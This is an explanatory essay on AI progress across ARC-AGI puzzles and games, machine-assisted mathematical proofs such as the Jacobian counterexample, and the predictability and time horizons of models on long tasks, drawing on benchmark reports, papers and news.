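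Chollet suspected that o3's score was partly due to heavy use of computing power, and compared its performance to cracking a code with a supercomputer. That criticism doesn't apply to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% at 67 cents per puzzle, about 30,000 times cheaper than o3, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the tests.

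In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules that are more difficult to find by exhaustive search. Human testers took an average of five minutes per puzzle. In ARC Prize's 2025 results, plain models such as Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0%, R1 scored 1.3%, and o3 at its high setting scored 6.5%. If o3 had learned a general method for finding rules, its score should not have fallen so far, although the new puzzles were also harder for people.

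A public competition the same year attracted 1,455 teams. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report a top score of 24%, on a budget of about 42 cents per puzzle. They say the year's main theme was the refinement loop, in which a system keeps revising its program for a particular puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

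These scores have made some of Chollet's claims outdated. He wrote that deep learning has "basically no ability" to produce structural abstractions, and that program search would have to supply them. The models that now solve the puzzles still appear to be neural networks that search by writing text, though Anthropic and OpenAI publish too little to rule out separate search software. The results so far fit Bengio's view better than the idea of a hybrid of networks and hand-written rules. Chollet was right, though, that making plain models larger would not be enough.

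### Games without instructions

In the grid puzzles, the player learns from examples someone else chose. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games with no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In the terms used for rats, the player must learn both where actions lead and which outcomes have value.

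The score depends on how few actions the player needs. At launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each completed level was

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A program that takes 100 actions where the person took ten scores 1%, not 10%. Percentages on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore not comparable with those on the grid puzzles. A program that finished every level but took 1.8 times as many actions as the person would score about 30%.

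People with no previous experience could solve all the games. The best AI score at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though ARC Prize's revised figures in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Claude Opus 4.8, which could solve 72% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, scored only about 1.5%. The best scores then rose to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

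ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a second score, 99.9%, from the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and to summarise long histories.

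Many reports, including one by the news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still discussed the same two Astra scores from September.

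### Memory, effort and tools

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, had already shown how much a harness can matter. The official harness at the time deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again. When Bigio and Sanders preserved its reasoning and summarised older history instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

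Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. A person who forgot their own thoughts after each move would also play badly, and if they solved the puzzle once their memory returned, we wouldn't credit the memory with solving it. The result is therefore evidence that the model's reasoning matters and has to build up over many actions.

The harness also can't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol, so something in the model itself must have improved. When the harness preserved its reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones. Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games using a harness with similar features. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness.

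ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

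On the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score and cut the cost by about a third, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. But at the "none" effort setting, the model can still write notes and build on them, and it is still a network that OpenAI trained to reason, so the setting doesn't remove reasoning the way turning off search does in a Go program. The effort setting is also a poor measure of how much the model reasons, since "none" did twice as well as "low" on the standard harness. Nobody outside OpenAI can see what the Provider Adapter preserves, which makes the 96.7% hard to interpret.

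Astra's notes give more direct evidence. It described games in its own shorthand, recording positions as coordinates and plans as ordered steps, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that only tried moves until something worked could hardly finish in so few actions. The notes look like the structural abstractions that Chollet described, although a stricter test would be to change a rule in the notes and see whether the model's moves changed to match.

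In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, for combat, for the patrols' movements, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Chollet proposed a similar combination, in which a network decides which programs to write and the programs do the exact calculation. The human testers had no such tools, so the result reflects both the model and its software.

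Harnesses that people design for particular games, however, may not work on others. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had supplied the understanding, and it didn't transfer. More software doesn't always help, either. ARC Prize reports that one of the prize-winning entries in a 2026 competition did best with all its extra software switched off.

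Stored knowledge can also produce high scores on the public games. Agno, which makes software for agents, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% when it started with what GPT-5.6 Sol had learned about the games. A player with good notes doesn't have to discover the rules, so a high score on known games is weak evidence that a model can learn new ones.

### New puzzles from familiar parts

Training on similar puzzles probably explains part of the progress on all three versions. Each version's format became public on release, so AI companies could have generated many similar puzzles for training. Opus 4.8 scored 72% on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap could be because the model had practised grids but not games, or because it could infer rules from examples but was bad at exploring and its harness gave it a poor memory. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed without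 knowing what the companies trained on.

The test puzzles are hidden and have their own rules, so memorised answers can't fully explain a model's success on them. But a model could know all the parts of a puzzle it has never seen. If there were 50 basic ideas, such as enclosing, filling and reflecting, and each puzzle combined three of them in order, there would be 50³ = 125,000 possible puzzles. A model could learn the 50 ideas from practice but would still have to find the right combination for each puzzle.

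Chollet thinks intelligence always works like this. His "kaleidoscope hypothesis" is that the world is made of a fairly small number of elements that recur in endless combinations, so nothing people meet is entirely new. If he is right, learning more patterns and reasoning better are compatible explanations, because training supplies the elements and reasoning combines them to fit the case. The weak scores of plain models, which have the elements, and of Joffe and Eliasmith's solver, which has a method for combining them, suggest that neither is enough alone.

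### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called the model a "meaningful step change", but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop also said there was not enough evidence to call it AGI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow range of skills. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is seldom true outside a game. Every game also has a definite end and a goal set by ARC Prize's designers, although Astra had to discover that goal for itself.

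## Mathematics: machine proofs and the choice of problems

Anyone playing an ARC-AGI-3 game can assume that there is a way to win, but a mathematician who starts on an open problem may not know whether the statement is true or what a proof of it would look like. Plato's *Meno* turns this kind of situation into a paradox. Looking for an answer seems useless, because people who already know it don't need to look, and people who don't know it wouldn't recognise it if they found it.

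Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the paradox in 1966 to argue that discovery depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. He held that seeing a problem means sensing that things nobody has yet connected belong together. Scientists use this sense to judge which problems are good and where to look for a solution. He concluded that someone whose knowledge was entirely explicit could neither have a problem nor work on one.

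Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that people can know exactly what would count as a solution without having one. They need only a generator, which produces candidates, and a test for whether a candidate is a solution. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can look for a counterexample with no inkling of the answer, by going through these even numbers in order and checking whether any two primes add up to each. The number 28 is not a counterexample, because 5 + 23 = 28.

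But trying every candidate is as hopeless for a long proof as for a game of Go. Simon therefore also claimed that heuristics, rules of thumb that somebody could write down, guide the generator. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate claims and argue that machines have confirmed the first but not the second. They use this argument to support their own proposed theory of computer memory, but their account of the dispute doesn't depend on that theory.

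### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof follows Simon's design closely. Its test is Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step.

Suppose a prover has to show that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the prover can write a = r + r and b = s + s. It then has to name a number t for which a + b = t + t. If it names t = r + s, the rest is simple arithmetic and Lean accepts the proof. If it names t = r, it has to show that r + r + s + s = r + r, which is false unless s is zero. Lean's rules allow the prover to try either and don't indicate which is right.

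In AlphaProof, a language model suggests the steps. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the engineers trained it:

1. A version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement by trying possible steps in Lean.
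3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the training program used it to reinforce the language model, which could then solve harder problems.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of formal training problems as 80 million. Mistranslated problems probably did little harm at this stage, because each was still a statement to prove or disprove. The training method came from AlphaZero, with Lean replacing the rules of chess.

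In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. This score overstates how well the programs did against the students, because they needed up to three days for some problems, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

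During the competition, AlphaProof made up variations of each problem and trained on the ones it could prove until it solved the original. Similar test-time training helped programs with ARC-AGI puzzles. DeepMind's researchers published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and according to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledge that it is limited on other kinds of difficult problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 divides the work even more clearly. A language model proposes additions to the diagram, and a program with hand-written rules makes every deduction. In the olympiad problem, the model proposed adding a point E where a perpendicular from a corner of the triangle meets one of the lines. With E added, the program could find the similar triangles it needed, and it finished within 19 seconds. The rules of geometry can establish what follows from adding E, but they don't provide a reason to add it.

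### From contest problems to open ones

Later programs surpassed this result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean-based provers each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for North American undergraduates. General-purpose models also improved. Their best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected many errors in the problems in between. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge in February in which mathematicians posed ten research questions unlikely to be in any training data. Models solved more than half within a week.

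Machines succeed much less often on problems that nobody has solved. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor in which language models edit unfinished Lean proofs, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). One reason is that contest problems have known solutions, so existing methods are guaranteed to be able to solve them.

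On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was again about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). A 9% success rate would be extraordinary for a person working on famous open problems, but nobody outside the company can judge how hard the 4,000 were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

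### The Jacobian counterexample

A reader can partly check the best-established result of 2026 by hand. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Some of these maps are reversible. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v).

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is invertible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao restates this in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog What's new, as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility. A spiral ramp in a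 car park shows how local invertibility can hold without global invertibility. On a short stretch of the ramp, a car's latitude and longitude show where it is, but cars on three levels can share the same latitude and longitude.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

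f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). They are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

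f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Since three points end up in the same place, no inverse can recover the starting point. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in higher dimensions too, because the extra coordinates can stay unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a different proof checker from Lean.

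Checking the map doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients, which must satisfy 1,329 equations to make the determinant constant. Tao wrote that the construction looks like a "massive miracle" and that a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. In his "digestion" he rebuilt it by multiplying simpler polynomials, which removed most of the apparent coincidences, though one of them still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation. He used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

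Other explanations followed quickly. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July and Speyer had a geometric explanation, based on the tangent lines of a curve, by 23 July. Andy Jiang, who also used AI, gave another geometric explanation, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). So machines helped people understand the result as well as find it.

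### What a formal check leaves open

A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote in its language. Suppose a translator of Goldbach's conjecture writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, but the proof is trivial, since one of the two numbers can always be 1. So people have to compare the formal statement with the original. Experts who did this for AlphaProof Nexus found that some formal statements didn't match the conjectures.

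About 42% of OpenAI's 372 main results had a complete Lean proof, and the rest depend on ordinary checking. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

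In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem has a solution that the published paper doesn't explain.

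OpenAI's next major claim, on 26 October, was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the proof after checking that the formal statement corresponded to the problem. The Lean version is about a million lines long, and the committee members wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page ordinary version. In a talk, Macbeth (2025) had described almost this outcome as a nightmare, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of code that no human can follow.

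People have scrutinised later claims less. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, but that nobody had publicly documented a full review by human experts. Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a newspaper report that researchers have verified that proof, but this evidence is too indirect to rely on.

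### Where the guidance comes from

Lean can check that a step is valid, but it can't rate how promising an unfinished proof is. A search that relied on Lean alone would have no measure of progress until it found a complete proof. AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses other language models to compare unfinished proofs in pairs and judge which is more plausible, clearer or more original, then combines these judgements into Elo ratings that guide the search. Some of the unfinished proofs it produces have just one gap, but filling that gap would be as hard as proving the original statement, and Lean can't measure how little progress such a proof represents.

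Simon was right that generating candidates and testing them can produce new solutions. But the strongest programs are guided by judgement spread across a network's weights, rather than by rules of thumb that a person could read and apply. Chuma and colleagues conclude that discovery still has a tacit part, though the test has moved it.

A defender of Simon can point out that weights are numbers, which anyone with access can print in full. Chuma and colleagues reply that nobody can find in the printout the judgement that made a program drop a particular line, change it for a reason, and see what the program would have kept. That is true of a whole proof search today but too strong as a general claim, because such judgements may be hard to state but not impossible. Researchers did something similar with Leela's chess network. When they weakened its tendency to choose safe moves, it solved most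 of the puzzles it had got wrong.

These programs also make Polanyi's foreknowledge less mysterious. AlphaProof can favour a promising step before it has found the proof because earlier proofs have shaped its weights. This is close to Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A program can therefore have information about where an answer lies before finding it, which is enough to avoid the paradox in the *Meno*.

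A formal proof is the purest logic in any of the cases so far, but logic alone doesn't find one. Pattern detection and logic do different jobs here, as the popular claim says. However, AlphaProof developed its intuition through training based on whether Lean accepted its own proof attempts, rather than by learning passively.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, according to an unofficial transcript, Tao distinguishes a project's explicit goal, such as proving a theorem, from its implicit goals, such as training its authors to solve other problems. People usually achieve several of these goals together, but an AI tool can achieve the explicit goal without the implicit ones, which worries Tao. He has also observed that people who obtain results by prompting a model often can't answer questions about them, and that fewer talks, workshops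 and collaborations follow.

The Jacobian counterexample is a partial exception, because dozens of further papers appeared within a week, many written with AI. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an earlier OpenAI result has also inspired new work. But extending a result doesn't prove that the author understands it, especially if a model helped write the paper.

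People can cause the same problem without machines. The American mathematician William Thurston recalled that other researchers left the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, within a couple of years after he proved major theorems about them. His papers explained little of the background, so newcomers struggled to follow them. He concluded that people want personal understanding more than knowledge.

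*Tao's Rule of Thumb*, a forum discussion, attributes to Tao the suggestion that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. One participant objected that chess players trust an engine's moves without being able to explain them. But a chess move only has to win the game, whereas mathematicians also use proofs to find methods for other problems. Still, a result can be useful before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his work, although he didn't know whether anybody understood it. Nobody had finished checking the proof at the time, so relying on it was a risk.

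### Who chooses the problems

In most of the cases above, people chose the problem. Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces the conjecture to a proposal from 1884. People also selected and translated the open problems for AlphaProof Nexus. The programs do choose some problems themselves. AlphaProof invented variations of the olympiad questions, but only as practice for a question it had already been given.

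OpenAI's October release may include a more interesting exception. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. Even if the mathematicians are right, the company decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

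Easier access to solutions also affects how people choose problems. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions secret. Polanyi would have expected a good sense of which problems to pursue to become more valuable as answers became easier to get.

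### Can a machine have taste?

Mathematicians call the ability to judge which problems, ideas and definitions are worth pursuing "taste", and some evidence suggests that machines are acquiring it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who speaks of "original ingenious ideas", and says that Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to disprove the conjecture, was also impressed. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, a kind of multidimensional table. If reviewers confirm this, the models have produced separate answers and also a tool that works on many problems, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by a good idea.

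A commenter on the blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* argues that nothing in taste is beyond a machine, because taste is a way of managing complexity that people could teach to one another and therefore to a machine. Models in AlphaProof Nexus already compare unfinished proofs for clarity and originality, though only to help prove a given statement.

However, the greatest machine results depend heavily on earlier human choices. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that no comparable starting point exists for its unsolved second part, and guesses that a solution is far off. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that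 people created. But human mathematicians also build on structures they inherited, which makes this objection weaker than it looks.

Opinions of the manuscripts differ. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought their release began a new era. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems, but AI produced that ranking, so it isn't independent evidence of the models' taste. In a 2024 experiment, more than 100 researchers in language processing rated a language model's research ideas as more original than experts' but slightly less feasible. The experimenters also found that the model was unreliable at judging its own ideas, though models have changed a great deal since.

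Taste is hard to train by the method that worked for proofs, because the feedback comes so late. Lean can check a short proof almost at once, but judging a new concept can take a century, as Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed in a July 2026 interview. Developers could instead reward a model for predicting which ideas mathematicians already admire, but the model would then learn the profession's biases too. Bessis complains in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians give the best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and no credit for good definitions. A fairer test would have a model and a panel of experts each choose a hundred new problems, keep hidden who chose which, and count after ten years how many from each set had led to further work.

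## Long tasks: what follows when a capable system pursues goals

In his December 2024 talk, Sutskever argued that machines become harder to predict as they reason more. A mathematician can check a machine's proof without having foreseen any of its steps, but many long tasks have no such check, so people need to know in advance roughly what the machine will do.

CEOInterviews quotes Sutskever as saying that deep learning had so far been "very predictable", because it replicated the gut feeling a person has in a tenth of a second. He didn't explain why that made it predictable, but presumably he meant that people have the same gut feeling. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a dog can guess how a network trained to label photographs will label it. If a system works through many steps, people may not be able to guess its conclusion at a glance. An observer who can guess each step with 95% accuracy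 will guess a chain of 20 steps only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). According to Reuters, Sutskever said that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players.

However, different steps can lead to the same conclusion. Two people who multiply 17 by 24 in different ways should both get 408. When a question has one right answer, better reasoning makes a system's answer easier to predict for anyone who knows the right answer.

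The claim that intuitive systems are predictable is also doubtful. In the same talk, Sutskever called current language models "strangely unreliable" and said they get confused (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*). Networks' quick judgements can also differ from people's, as when the Go program KataGo treated a doomed ring of stones as safe.

Networks can now do much more without written reasoning than a person can do in a tenth of a second. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, answering without a chain of thought, could probably solve half of the problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. People have no gut feeling about the answer to a half-hour problem, so they can't use intuition to predict the network's answer.

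### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Chess programs are unpredictable in one respect and very predictable in another. If a player's Elo rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For an engine rated 1,000 points above its opponent, the expected score E is 1/(1 + 0.00316) = 0.997. A spectator can predict that the engine will score about 997 points in 1,000 games without being able to foresee its moves. Anyone who could always foresee them could play as well as the engine.

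The spectator can make this prediction because the engine plays to win and is good at it. The same reasoning applies to other capable systems only if people know what goals those systems have. It also helps that every legal chess move is acceptable. Someone who asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flight may assume it won't lie to the airline about their age, but nobody has given the agent a complete list of acceptable actions. In such a task, people need to predict something about the steps as well as the result.

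### Do longer chains of thought make errors more random?

Another form of unpredictability is easier to measure, which is whether a system makes the same mistake each time it tries a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its average is right, so all the error is from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

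The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge and AI safety. The researchers also gave the models software bugs to fix and recorded which tests each attempt passed. On questions that led models to reason for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance.

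Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the cause. A model may instead write more when its reasoning isn't settling on an answer, as a person may talk for longer when unsure.

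Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

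Averaging several answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. Sutskever had similarly suggested in his talk that models could evaluate several answers before settling on one. This works for written answers, but an agent can't average an email it has already sent with alternatives.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason for caution is that error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a model reduces its bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05, its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. The researchers also chose tasks on which the training objective probably matched what people wanted. They warn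 that if it doesn't match, bias towards the wrong objective could come to dominate. All the models they tested are older than those companies were offering in late 2026.

The results don't confirm Sutskever's argument either, because Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency in a system's mistakes, while Sutskever was describing surprises that come from its competence. A chess engine can play the same move every time it sees a position, so that its variance is zero, and still surprise a grandmaster.

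### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

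METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase, or about six doublings in 29 months. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 but could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to measure beyond that.

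Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability and that the tasks cover only software development. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. These figures correspond to a slope (β) of about 0.6, which gives a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon a 20% chance of success. A manager who can't check the work should therefore use the 80% horizon.

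The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

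A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons thus overstates how much the models had improved.

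Some critics think the tasks are the main problem. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR does, that a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. These conditions favour systems trained with reward. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

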